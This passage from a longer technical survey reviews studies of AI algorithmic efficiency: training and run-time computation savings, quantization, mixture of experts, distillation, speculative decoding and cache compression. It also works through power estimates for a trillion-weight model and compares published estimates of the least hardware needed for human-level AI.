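The method may confuse the effects of better algorithms with those of more computation, because it treats all laboratories at a given date as equally good and newer models usually also had more computation. Parker Whitfill argued in a critique that the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. Anson Ho, who wrote the Epoch AI article, calls this "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

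### Which improvements made the difference?

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to trace the 22,000-fold gain to particular inventions. They built a small, 3.6-million-weight Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. They then swapped one modern part at a time for an older one and measured how much more computation the model needed to reach the same loss.

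Most changes made little difference. The largest gain, 1.87-fold, came from moving the step that rescales numbers between layers. A newer rule for adjusting the weights gave a 1.67-fold gain, a newer way of marking each word's position 1.44-fold, and a change to the function each artificial neuron applies 1.17-fold.

The gains also overlapped. Multiplying them together, along with the gain from replacing the LSTM (the leading design before the Transformer), predicts a 21.7-fold improvement, but Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues measured 7.9-fold when they compared a complete modern Transformer with an LSTM. They liken this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The engine would probably run worse there than in a Model T, so replacing one part at a time exaggerates what each part contributed. They then factored in published estimates for improvements they couldn't test: twofold for mixture-of-experts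 designs, about threefold for better data and 1.6-fold for better ways of splitting text into tokens. That brings the total at small scale to about 76-fold, far below 22,000-fold.

They found most of the missing gain by varying the scale. They trained LSTMs and Transformers of up to 29 million weights and fitted a curve to each design:

loss above the minimum = A × (training computation)^−α

The exponent α was 0.067 for the LSTM and 0.093 for the Transformer, so the Transformer's loss falls faster as computation grows. On these curves, the Transformer's gain is proportional to the LSTM's training computation to the power 0.28 (1 − 0.067 ÷ 0.093), so it nearly doubles with each tenfold increase in that computation. The gain was 7.9-fold at a loss that small models could reach, 29-fold at a lower loss, and, by extrapolation, about 77-fold at the scale of 2017. Putting the older parts back into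 the Transformer lowered its exponent only slightly, to 0.089.

A second change was in how developers divide a training budget between more weights and more text, and its benefit also depended on scale. A rule published in 2020 led to models that were too large for the amount of text, and the 2022 study that introduced the model Chinchilla corrected it. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues calculate that the correction cut the computation needed 3.7-fold at the scale of 2023. They assume that developers followed the first rule and then the second, but couldn't confirm this for many models.

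For a 2023 training run of 1.3 × 10²² operations, their reconstruction is

352 (LSTM to Transformer) × 3.7 (Chinchilla) × 2.6 (everything else) ≈ 3,400

The paper reports that better algorithms cut the computation needed by a factor of 3,360 from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1-fold a year. The two scale-dependent changes account for 88% of that gain, measured in logarithms because the gains multiply.

The total is uncertain because the LSTM runs stop about five orders of magnitude short of the scale in question. Varying the difference between the two exponents by up to 25% in either direction, while keeping the curves matched to the measurements at 10¹⁶ operations, gives totals from 485 to 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave 6,930, the figure that Tadepalli uses. The two changes account for most of the gain across these cases, so that conclusion is more certain than the total.

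The result also makes any single "rate of progress" hard to interpret, because it depends on the baseline. For a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts Transformers, the gain over LSTMs grows by 63% a year, while the gain over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold. The gain over LSTMs grows as the models get larger, even if nobody invents a new algorithm.

### What carries over to a small machine?

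Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved only about 20-fold over the period for models trained with 10¹⁶ operations, less than the 32-fold gain they attribute to ten years of hardware progress under Moore's law. Someone planning a brain-sized machine therefore can't assume the gains that large laboratories have seen.

How much of the gain is lost depends on whether the machine has to do its own training. At 1 pJ per operation, twenty watts allows 2 × 10¹³ operations a second, or about 6 × 10²⁰ in a year, which is a twentieth of the 2023 training run. On the fitted curves, the Transformer's gain at that scale would be about 150-fold instead of 352-fold, so a machine that trained itself for a year would lose more than half of the gain. A machine that only runs a finished model avoids this loss because the training took place in a data centre. But the model still has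 to fit on the machine, and the evidence for large gains comes from models that grew along with the computation used to train them.

Some improvements may help small models more than large ones. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained models with the published methods and public text collections of each year from 2019 to 2025, using at most 10¹⁹ operations, and compared them on ten fairly easy tests. Better text gave a 12-fold gain and better methods a 3.7-fold gain. They suspect that text quality, the source of the larger gain, matters less in large models, which have room to absorb poor text along with the good.

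Their yearly rate is still low. They measured a 1.57-fold gain a year with both improvements together, or about 15-fold over six years. Multiplying the separate savings, 12 and 3.7, would give 44-fold. The measured gain is about a third of that, a shortfall similar to the one between 21.7 and 7.9 in the LSTM comparison. This is another reason to distrust forecasts that multiply separate savings together.

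### Large savings at modest ability

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) reports results that seem to suggest the opposite. The study covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025 and uses their scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, adjusted so that guessing earns nothing. It fits a single equation in which a model's score depends on its training computation, release period and developer.

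Progress shared across the whole field came to 7.5-fold between the first period, which ended in September 2023, and the last, which began in July 2024. Among the best models, growth in computation dwarfed this. The leading model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, with a score of 30.2%, and in the last it was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, with 84.6% and nearly 5,000 times the training computation. The extra computation is enough to explain the entire improvement. (OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's training computation, so this relies on an outside estimate.)

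The savings were much larger for modest ability. The smallest amount of computation a major developer used to reach a score of 15% fell 50-fold in about two years. With smaller developers included, it fell about 8,000-fold.

The equation accounts quite well for the 50-fold drop from Google's Flan-UL2 to NVIDIA's Minitron 4B. Shared progress contributes a factor of 7.5 and NVIDIA's estimated advantage over Google a factor of about 10, for a combined factor of about 75. Most of that gain went into cutting the computation, and the rest raised the score from 16.6% to 18.0%. Minitron is another case of imitation, because NVIDIA made it by cutting down a larger model and retraining it to reproduce the original's output. The 50-fold figure excludes the computation that trained the original.

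The 8,000-fold figure deserves less weight. Mertens and colleagues mention it without a breakdown. To reach it, one developer's methods or one model's peculiarities would have to add a thousandfold gain to the shared progress. Efficiency can vary widely, by 41-fold between the 10th and 90th percentiles even among one company's models, but picking the most efficient of several hundred models also favours lucky results and models tuned to the test. A score of 15% is also far below what leading models achieve, so the figure doesn't show that anyone could shrink a leading model 8,000-fold.

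These findings are compatible with gains that grow with scale. Mertens and colleagues' data begin in late 2022, well after the Transformer had become dominant, so their starting point already includes the Transformer's gain. The later gains include those from imitation and careful choice of data, which can help small models a great deal. The shared gain may still favour large models. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models into halves by training computation, their coefficients imply a shared gain of about 50-fold in the upper half and 1.7-fold in the lower half. Each half has only 61 models, and the lower figure is statistically indistinguishable from no gain.

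### The saving at run time

Companies publish prices more readily than the computation behind an answer. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) used prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to estimate how fast the price of reaching a given test score fell. For each model, they multiplied the number of tokens it used on a test by the lowest price any provider charged per token. This accounts for newer models often writing much more to reach an answer. They kept only the models that no earlier model beat on both price and score. The price of a given score fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold a year on competition mathematics.

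Prices can fall without any technical progress if sellers accept smaller profits. To remove that effect, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues looked only at open-weight models. Any company can download and run these, so competition should keep their prices close to the cost of running them. On the science questions, the rate dropped to 4.6-fold a year. They then removed hardware progress, using an estimate that the cost of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year:

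4.6 × 0.7 ≈ 3.2-fold a year

They attribute this remainder to better algorithms. The 90% interval is wide, from 1.5-fold to 6.8-fold. The mathematics test gives nearly the same rate, 3.3-fold, with an interval from 1.4-fold to 7.9-fold.

The remainder covers everything except hardware and profit, so it would also include gains from fuller batches and better serving software. It also depends heavily on which models are counted. Across all open-weight models, including those that were neither the cheapest nor the best, the adjusted price of a given science score didn't fall at all. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues suggest that many developers were pursuing other goals, such as speed. Before these adjustments, the yearly fall ranged from 1.7-fold for the lowest scores to 31-fold for the highest.

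Energy is a more direct measure than price for estimating power needs. A 2025 study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, cited by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, found that energy efficiency improved 3.1-fold between 2023 and 2025 with hardware held constant. That is about 1.8-fold a year, towards the low end of the range estimated from prices.

All these rates are for a fixed level of ability, but users have generally moved to more capable models. Developers used the savings, and more, to increase ability. As models grew and wrote out longer reasoning, the price of running the best available model on these tests rose between 3-fold and 18-fold a year over the same period.

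### Estimates from 2026

Other recent estimates of the rate vary widely. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, had fallen 700-fold by 2026. Tadepalli combined four earlier estimates, giving half the weight to the one based on prices. The table converts each result to a yearly rate.

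| Source | What it covers | Reduction per year | Stated range |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Training, image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | None |
| Ho and colleagues | Training, language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues | Training, at each year's typical scale, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold | Very wide |
| Patel and Han | Training, small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6-fold | 1.5 to 1.7 |
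| Mertens and colleagues | Training, shared progress only, 2023–2024 | About 3.5-fold | None |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Training to GPT-2's level, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold | None |
| Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues | Running, from prices, 2024–2025 | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Tadepalli | Training and running combined | 2.5-fold | 1.5 to 7.5 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess | 10-fold | 2 to 50 |

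Epoch AI's figure is the highest partly because it includes the later stages of training, in which developers teach a finished language model to reason and follow instructions. There is little public data on those stages, and Ho says his guess might change from day to day. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of sixfold a year for training and says savings at run time have been similar. *The Closing Window* (2026) puts the published range for training at 3-fold to 60-fold.

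Several of the best-known figures cluster around threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three that imply the computation needed halves every six to eight months. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they don't measure the same thing. One is Ho and colleagues' rate for training, another is the rate from prices, and the third is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. For the power of a machine that runs a finished model, the relevant rates are 3.2-fold from prices and 1.8-fold from energy, both based on about two years of data.

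## Which changes to a model lower the power it takes to run?

Developers can change a finished model to cut the operations it performs per token, the bytes it moves per token or the bytes it stores. Cutting operations or bytes moved saves power, while cutting bytes stored also lets the model run on a smaller machine.

| Technique | Operations per token | Bytes moved per token | Bytes stored |
|---|---|---|---|
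| Fewer bits per weight | Same number, each cheaper | Fewer | Fewer |
| Mixture of experts (using a few of the weights for each token) | Fewer | Fewer, mainly with few users | Same |
| Distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one) | Fewer | Fewer | Fewer |
| Speculative decoding (drafting tokens and checking them together) | More | Fewer, mainly with few users | Slightly more |
| Smaller caches | Often fewer for long texts | Fewer for long texts | Fewer, but only for the cache |

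### Fewer bits per weight

Developers often release models with 16-bit weights. To store them in 4 bits each, a program divides the weights into small blocks and finds a scale factor for each block. It then rounds each weight to the nearest of 16 levels and stores that level's number in place of the weight. The processor uses the scale factor to recover an approximate weight.

The scale factors take up space too. *Measuring the Energy Cost of Completing Tasks with Quantized Language-Model Agents* (Abkin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an 8-bit format with a 16-bit scale factor for every 32 weights, so each weight takes 8 + 16 ÷ 32 = 8.5 bits. The paper's 4-bit file averages 4.88 bits per weight, partly because it keeps some weights at 6 bits. Going from 8 bits to 4 therefore shrinks the file 1.7-fold. With NVIDIA's NVFP4 format, the reduction is about 1.8-fold, according to *Beyond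 Output Matching* (2026).

Storing a model's numbers in 8 bits instead of 16 halves the bytes but cuts energy use by less than half. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared 28 pairs of 16-bit and 8-bit models on NVIDIA processors, with each model serving as many requests as it could handle. The 8-bit versions used 27% less energy and scored a median of 0.15 points lower across seven tests, a statistically insignificant difference.

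Lowering a model's precision can increase its energy use when a machine handles few requests at once. Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do the Joules Go?*, found that 8-bit models used a median of 30% more energy than 16-bit ones with 8 to 16 requests at a time, but 11% less with 65 to 256. They attribute the increase to the extra steps needed to convert and rescale numbers, which outweigh the savings in small batches. A chip designed around low-precision weights could avoid much of this extra work.

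Accuracy is harder to preserve at 4 bits. Abkin and colleagues cite a study in which 4-bit weights lowered accuracy by 10 to 15% on realistic agent tasks. But *Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) reports that several 4-bit models came close to their 16-bit accuracy after further training to reproduce the original model's outputs.

### Mixture of experts

A mixture-of-experts model splits the largest part of each layer into many small networks, called experts. For every token, a small router scores the experts, sends the token to the few with the highest scores and combines their outputs. The model doesn't run the other experts for that token. In Kimi K3, a large Chinese model, the router picks 16 of 896 experts, and two more process every token, according to *GC-MoE K3* (2026). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which stores 1.6 trillion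 weights and uses 49 billion of them, or 3%, for each token.

Chung and colleagues compared two Qwen 3 models of similar size on NVIDIA's B200. The mixture-of-experts model uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion weights per token, while the dense model uses all 32 billion. The mixture-of-experts model used nearly ten times fewer weights per token, but this lowered energy per token only by a factor of 3.56. A larger mixture-of-experts model needed more energy than the dense one, even though it uses only 22 billion of its 235 billion weights per token. It had to run on more processors because all its weights must be in memory.

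Those comparisons match models by size, not accuracy. Price data from Gundlach and colleagues, which give some idea of quality, show that among open models, mixture-of-experts models get most of the best scores at medium and high prices, while dense models are cheaper at the lowest scores. The mixture-of-experts models are often newer, though, so other improvements may explain part of their lead.

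### Distillation

Distillation trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of a large one, the teacher. Both process the same text. At each position, the teacher assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's, as *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) explains. The student has fewer weights to store, fetch and multiply.

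A smaller model uses less energy, but it also tends to be less capable. In measurements on NVIDIA processors, *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) reports 0.68 J per token for a model with 7 billion weights and 0.27 J, about 60% less, for one with 1 billion. On the paper's quality scale, an ordinary 7-billion-weight model scored 0.90 and a distilled 1-billion-weight model scored 0.70, more than a fifth lower.

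Distilling a mixture-of-experts model into a dense one can greatly reduce the memory needed while keeping the amount of arithmetic the same. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026) starts with a model that stores 30.5 billion weights and uses 3.3 billion of them per token. The dense model has 3.3 billion weights in total, so it fits in about a ninth of the space.

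Better data and design can also shrink a model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that a new base model with 552 billion weights roughly matches the 1.6-trillion-weight DeepSeek-V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding. The new model has another 196 billion weights in a lookup memory, so it needs about half as much storage as V4-Pro.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small, fast drafter predicts the next few tokens. The large model then processes all the predictions in a single pass, reading its weights once, and computes the token it would have produced at each position. It keeps the predictions before the first mismatch and adds one token of its own. If it keeps three predictions, one reading of the weights produces four tokens. Quality shouldn't suffer, because the large model checks every predicted token.

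Ma, Afzal and colleagues (2026), in *Only Accepted Tokens Count*, tested 11 models on NVIDIA's H100 and H200. With one user, the best drafter for each model cut energy per token by a median of 54%. For Qwen3-14B, a dense model, energy per token fell from 5.6 J to 2.6 J. These tests used coding prompts, and drafters are less accurate at predicting ordinary conversation.

The technique saves less when combined with batching or a mixture of experts. Batching already shares each reading of the weights among users, and with 64 requests the best savings ranged from 15 to 52%. In a mixture of experts, each guessed token may need different experts, so checking several tokens means reading more weights. With one user, savings were 15 to 39% for the five mixture-of-experts models and 54 to 77% for the dense ones.

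### Smaller caches

Reading the key-value cache, the model's record of earlier tokens, takes longer as the text grows. *Re-Reading Is Not Free* (2026) reports that with about 1,000 tokens, reading the cache took 1 to 3% of the time needed to generate each new token. With 93,000 tokens, it took 45% for one model and 68% for another.

Designers can shrink the cache by having parts of the model share records, by limiting some layers to a fixed distance back in the text, or by compressing each record. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) describes a design that stores 576 numbers where a comparable one stores 2,048, and other designs that replace most of the cache with a fixed-size summary. In tests reported in *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths* (2026), energy per token rose clearly with text length in models with the older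 design, without shared records, and much less in models that share them.

DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash combines several of these methods. Apart from a small part of fixed size, its cache takes 890 bytes per token, 1/437 as much as in the company's first model. A million tokens therefore need 0.9 GB instead of about 390 GB. Writing a token takes only a quarter more operations when the text is a million tokens long than when it is 4,000. DeepSeek reports that storing the cache in 4 bits lowers quality slightly. The company gives counts of bytes and operations but no measurements of energy.

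### Combining the savings on a trillion-weight model

The six-card machine draws 6 kW for one user. The estimates below of how each technique changes that power assume the same 40 tokens a second, 120 pJ for each byte moved, 1 pJ for each MAC and 200 W to keep each card on. They ignore the cache because the text is short.

With 4-bit weights the model takes up 500 GB, which fits on three cards:

40 × (60 J + 1 J) + 3 × 200 W ≈ 3,000 W

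If the model also uses only 5% of its weights for each token, it moves 25 GB and performs a twentieth of the operations:

40 × (3 J + 0.05 J) + 3 × 200 W ≈ 720 W

| Model | Stored | Cards | Power at 40 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8-bit | 1,000 GB | 6 | 6,000 W |
| Dense, 4-bit | 500 GB | 3 | 3,000 W |
| 4-bit, using 5% of weights per token | 500 GB | 3 | 720 W |
| The same, with speculative decoding | Slightly over 500 GB | 3 | 690 W |
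| Dense student with 50 billion 4-bit weights | 25 GB | 1 | 320 W |

Halving the bytes and then using a twentieth of the weights cuts the power about 8-fold rather than 40-fold, because the three cards needed to hold the weights use 600 W just to stay on. Speculative decoding is assumed here to save 30% of the energy for fetching and arithmetic, about the median for the mixtures of experts that Ma and colleagues tested. It barely lowers the total because fetching and arithmetic use only 120 W after the first two changes.

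The machine would recover the missing savings if it had more work to do. Three cards can read 25 GB in about 1 ms, so in principle they could generate almost 1,000 tokens a second at under 4 J each, a 40-fold improvement on the original 150 J. Fixed delays of about a millisecond per token, like those measured on the B300, would roughly halve that speed, but even then the output would appear faster than one person could read it.

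The dense student in the last row needs as many operations and moves as many bytes as the mixture of experts. It takes up one litre instead of three and uses less than half the power, because it stores a twentieth as many weights. The measured losses from distillation make it doubtful that such a student could match the original. The storage figures are also slightly low, because at the 4.88 bits per weight of Abkin and colleagues' file, the trillion-weight model would need 610 GB and a fourth card.

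With 100 users, the savings fail to multiply for another reason. Suppose each token uses a random 5% of the weights. The chance that none of 100 tokens needs a particular weight is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the machine still has to read almost all the weights at every step. Leaving out the power to keep the cards on, the energy per token falls from 2.5 J to 0.9 J:

| | Weights | Caches | Arithmetic | Total |
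|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, 8-bit | 1.2 J | 0.3 J | 1.0 J | 2.5 J |
| 4-bit, using 5% of weights per token | 0.6 J | 0.3 J | 0.05 J | 0.9 J |

Ma and colleagues measured the same effect. When they increased the number of requests from one to 32, the time between a user's tokens grew 9 to 34% on dense models and 2.5- to 4-fold on mixture-of-experts models.

### Intelligence per watt

In *Intelligence per Watt*, Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the combined progress of models and chips. They collected over a million questions, about half of them real chatbot prompts and the rest mostly reasoning problems. Models small enough to run locally answered one question at a time while software recorded the processor's power every 50 milliseconds. An answer to a reasoning or knowledge question counted as correct if it matched the known answer. For chat prompts, another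 model judged whether the answer was at least as good as one from a much larger model. The score is average accuracy divided by average power.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Processor | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Correct answers | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00079 | 0.0018 | 0.0042 |
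| Implied average power | 290 W | 270 W | 170 W |

Accuracy per watt rose 5.3-fold in two years. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute a factor of 3.1 to models and 1.7 to chips. The share of correct answers also rose 3.1-fold, while the implied power, calculated in the table's last row as accuracy divided by accuracy per watt, fell 1.7-fold. The factor of 3.1 therefore describes more correct answers for the same power, not less power for the same answers. The earlier estimate of 1.8-fold a year for energy at run time rests on this factor, so it is weaker evidence that a model of fixed ability needs less power.

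Accuracy per watt also leaves out how long an answer takes. Accuracy per joule includes that time. It rose 18-fold, about 3-fold from models and 5.9-fold from chips. On this measure chips contributed more, because newer ones also answer faster.

Sending easy questions to small models also saves energy. In a simulation of 80 million questions, Saad-Falcon and colleagues compared sending everything to a 235-billion-weight model with using four small models where possible. A router that chose the right model 80% of the time cut energy by 64%. Most of the saving came from the smaller models themselves, since the local processors they ran on were less efficient than those in data centres.

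### More tokens for each task

Reasoning models can cancel out these savings by writing long chains of reasoning before they answer. On the B200, Chung and colleagues found that models solving hard science problems with reasoning wrote about 10 times as many tokens as models in ordinary conversation and used 25 times as much energy per answer (4,625 J against 184 J). Each token also took more energy, because the longer texts filled the memory and the chip could serve fewer users at once.

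Part of that difference comes from the harder questions. Yang and Armour ran the same models on the same tests with reasoning switched on and off. Across 44 pairs, reasoning multiplied energy use by 3.7 on average and raised the score by a median of 4.5 points. In eight pairs, the model scored lower with reasoning on, often because it reached the length limit before finishing.

Longer answers can easily cancel a saving in energy per token. On the trillion-weight machine, at 40 tokens a second, the 4-bit mixture of experts uses 18 J per token, or 2.5 watt-hours for a 500-token answer, compared with 21 watt-hours for the dense 8-bit version. A reasoning answer of 7,000 tokens, about the average in Chung and colleagues' tests, would take 35 watt-hours on the same mixture of experts.

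Agents use still more, because they call a model repeatedly, run tools and read the results. *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026) collected 134 published estimates and adjusted them to include servers and cooling. The typical figures are 0.34 watt-hours for a short chat answer, 4.7 for a reasoning answer and 150 (range 60 to 290) for a coding agent's task. A brain uses 150 watt-hours in seven and a half hours. Most of the estimates come from models of energy use, and those for agents come mainly from token counts, so the agent figure is only rough.

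Abkin and colleagues measured agents directly, on 29 coding and data tasks. Their main model was a 30-billion-weight mixture of experts on an NVIDIA A100. A typical attempt used 2 to 7 kJ, or 0.6 to 1.9 watt-hours, far less than Bahi's figure, but these were a small model and mostly short tasks. They break the energy down as

energy per completed task = energy per token × tokens per attempt ÷ success rate × (total energy ÷ energy of model calls)

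Going from 8-bit to 4-bit weights saved 6 to 16% of the energy per token on average, but some tasks took more tokens. In one database query, the 4-bit model used 14% less energy per token but wrote 59% more tokens. With a further factor of 0.94 for energy spent outside the model calls, the completed task took 0.86 × 1.59 × 0.94 = 1.29 times as much energy. In the worst case, the 4-bit model used 3.5 times as much. Differences this clear appeared on only three tasks in each of the three main experiments.

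Failed attempts also use energy. If half of all attempts fail and each uses the same amount, every success takes twice the energy of a single attempt. *Energy per Successful Goal* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which a model with 8 billion weights finished all 30 of its tasks but got none of them right.

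## How little hardware would be left after a tenfold, hundredfold or thousandfold speedup?

A thousandfold gain in efficiency could cut the trillion-weight model's power use to about 6 W if the stored weights shrink along with the work done for each token, but only to about 1,200 W if they don't. For one user, the six-card machine uses about 4,800 W to fetch weights and do arithmetic, and 1,200 W to keep the cards ready. A better algorithm lowers the first figure directly, but it lowers the second only if the model fits on fewer cards.

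The table assumes 40 tokens a second for each copy of the model and, as before, 120 pJ per byte fetched, 1 pJ per multiply-accumulate and 200 W per card.

| | Now | 10-fold | 100-fold | 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Each token uses fewer weights, but the model stores as many** | | | | |
| Stored weights | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 1,000 GB |
| Power of six cards | 6,000 W | 1,700 W | 1,250 W | 1,200 W |
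| **The model also stores fewer weights** | | | | |
| Stored weights | 1,000 GB | 100 GB | 10 GB | 1 GB |
| Power on data-centre cards | 6,000 W (six cards) | 680 W (one card) | 250 W (one card) | 200 W (one card) |
| Power on a chip of the right size | 6,000 W | 600 W | 60 W | 6 W |
| **Developers spend the gain on more copies** | | | | |
| Copies on six cards | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Power of six cards | 6,000 W | 6,000 W | 6,000 W | 6,000 W |

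In the first case, the machine stays the same size and its power falls at most fivefold, however good the algorithm gets. A fivefold drop requires the model to fetch fewer weights, as a mixture of experts does. An algorithm that did less arithmetic but still fetched every weight would save at most 40 W.

The second case needs a chip sized for the model, because a data-centre card uses most of its power just staying on. A model with a billion 8-bit weights would need about 5 W to fetch the weights and do the arithmetic, plus perhaps 1 W of upkeep if that shrinks in proportion. This total is close to the 8.5 to 11.7 W that the Jetson's main chip drew when running a group of models that included one of this size, so ordinary chips can already run such a model on roughly the predicted power. It is doubtful whether a model this small could ever do what the large one does.

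The cache could also greatly increase power use in the thousandfold case. A small model with 1.5 GB of cache, which Qwen3-1.7B reaches after about 13,000 tokens, rereads more cache than weights for each new token. The fitted formula gives 0.19 J for each gigabyte of cache read, more than for a gigabyte of weights, so at 40 tokens a second the cache adds about 11 W to the 6 W. Developers would therefore have to shrink the cache as well as the weights. DeepSeek's compressed design would need only about 12 MB for the same length of text.

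Developers can also keep the same machine and use the speedup to run a more demanding model. Instead of running 1,000 small copies, they could run a model that would otherwise have needed 6,000 cards. So far they have mostly chosen more capable models, which is why the price of running the best ones has risen.

At past rates of improvement in running models, 1.8-fold to 3.2-fold a year, a tenfold gain takes two to four years and a thousandfold gain takes six to twelve. Nobody knows whether those rates will last that long. In a discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom 2*, one participant guessed that software alone might improve 10- to 1,000-fold before something else blocked progress.

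### Estimates of the least hardware for human-level AI

Several people have tried to estimate directly how little hardware a human-level AI would need if its algorithms were good. Their answers range from an old home computer to thousands of modern processors.

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, Byrnes gives a 75% chance that one gaming PC from January 2023, with an NVIDIA RTX 4090 graphics card, could run an AI at human speed if the AI could invent new science as well as the mathematician John von Neumann. He gives an 85% chance that a PC on sale in 2033 could run the same AI at a fifth of human speed or better. Both estimates assume that programmers have had about three years to improve the algorithm after it became widely known.

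The RTX 4090 performs about 8 × 10¹³ operations a second, close to Byrnes's upper limit of 10¹⁴ for the brain. It reads memory at 1 TB per second, so it could read 10 GB, his original figure for human knowledge, 100 times a second. Byrnes doubts that thinking requires even that much reading. A person may fail to connect a painting with an old drawing until a friend drops a hint, which suggests that most memories stay dormant until something prompts them. NVIDIA rates the card at 450 W, which is more than 20 brains use, and the rest of the PC draws additional power.

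Byrnes later raised his memory limit to 100 GB without changing the probabilities, because he had already allowed for error. But 100 GB would not fit in the card's 24 GB of memory, and reading it all would take a tenth of a second. If people do know that much, his estimate depends more on the idea that most of that knowledge can stay dormant, perhaps in slower memory elsewhere in the PC.

Cannell agrees that one graphics processor does enough arithmetic for a brain, but argues that it has less than a thousandth of the memory. Holding a network with as many synapses as a brain would take about 1,000 processors. Since each does enough arithmetic for one mind, the group could run 1,000 copies of the same mind at about brain speed, but the processors could not combine their arithmetic to make one copy think 1,000 times faster. He puts their total power use at roughly 1 MW, or 1 kW per copy.

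That estimate dates from 2021 and 2022, when processors had less memory. With 192 GB on each card, Cannell's 60 TB would fit on about 310 cards. Running a single copy would still take over 60 kW, because each card would need 200 W just to stay on. The figure of 1 kW per copy holds only if there is enough work for all the copies.

Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on the dangers of advanced AI, gives a far lower figure. Byrnes quotes him as saying he wouldn't be surprised if human ingenuity eventually got human-level AI to run on a home computer from 1995, though getting close might take a hundred or a thousand years. Yudkowsky thinks a superintelligence could probably get it to run on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982. Byrnes knows of no written argument for either claim. He doubts that the 16 MB of memory a 286 can address would hold enough knowledge, and he thinks the chip may be too slow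 to process live video.

The highest figure comes from Metaculus, a forecasting website. When Byrnes wrote, the median forecast from 108 people was that AI would need 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second five years after it was first shown to match people on a set test. That would take about 3,600 RTX 4090s. In the comments, Byrnes found only one specific argument for such a high number, which was that evolution should have brought neurons within a couple of orders of magnitude of the minimum energy physically needed to erase a bit. He objects that neurons spend much of their energy moving spikes from one place to another, which isn't computation.

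| Estimate | Least hardware | Power | Main premise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | A home computer from 1995 | Not given | Far better algorithms exist than the brain's |
| Byrnes | One RTX 4090 (75% chance) | 450 W for the card | The brain needs at most 10¹⁴ operations a second and stores little |
| Cannell | 1,000 processors for 1,000 copies | 1 kW per copy | The machine must store every synapse |
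| Metaculus median | 3 × 10¹⁷ operations a second | About 1.6 MW on RTX 4090s | No shared argument |

### Why the estimates differ

Byrnes and Cannell both reason from the brain. If it achieves human-level intelligence with 10¹⁴ operations a second, then some algorithm can too. But programmers still have to find that algorithm, and it has to suit their chips. Byrnes says that if he is wrong by a factor of 1,000 or more, the most likely reason is that researchers miss an important principle the brain uses and make up for it with brute force.

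Byrnes doubts that the missing part is very complicated, and thinks a small team could work out the necessary details by trial and error. Some people think instead that evolution filled the brain with so much finely tuned machinery that software will remain less efficient for a long time. Byrnes also expects only modest savings, perhaps a factor of two, from leaving out things an AI scientist doesn't need, such as a sense of smell.

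The brain is also a useful upper limit only if we know which details to leave out. Copying every detail could take far more computation than the brain itself uses, as with the pocket calculator simulated on a laptop.

Yudkowsky rejects the comparison more generally. In 2021, he and the AI researcher Richard Ngo discussed an estimate, based on the brain, that human-level AI would need 3 × 10¹⁴ weights. Yudkowsky pointed out that brains and computers use energy in such different ways that their wattages are "basically unanchored from each other". He expected the same to be true of computation once people understood how general intelligence works. Ngo wasn't convinced that learning more details would move everyone toward that view. Learning more about how humans pulled ahead of chimpanzees had moved him away from it.

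Yudkowsky's argument is a good reason for wide error bars, but not for expecting a figure as low as a 1995 computer's. If the amount of computation an AI needs is unconnected to the amount a brain uses, the AI could need more as easily as less.

Byrnes and Cannell disagree mostly about memory. Cannell thinks that if what a brain knows were compressed, using it would take more computation. For example, a small neural network can store a three-dimensional scene compactly, but it has to use all its weights to work out a single point, while a larger, tree-like index finds the point in a few steps.

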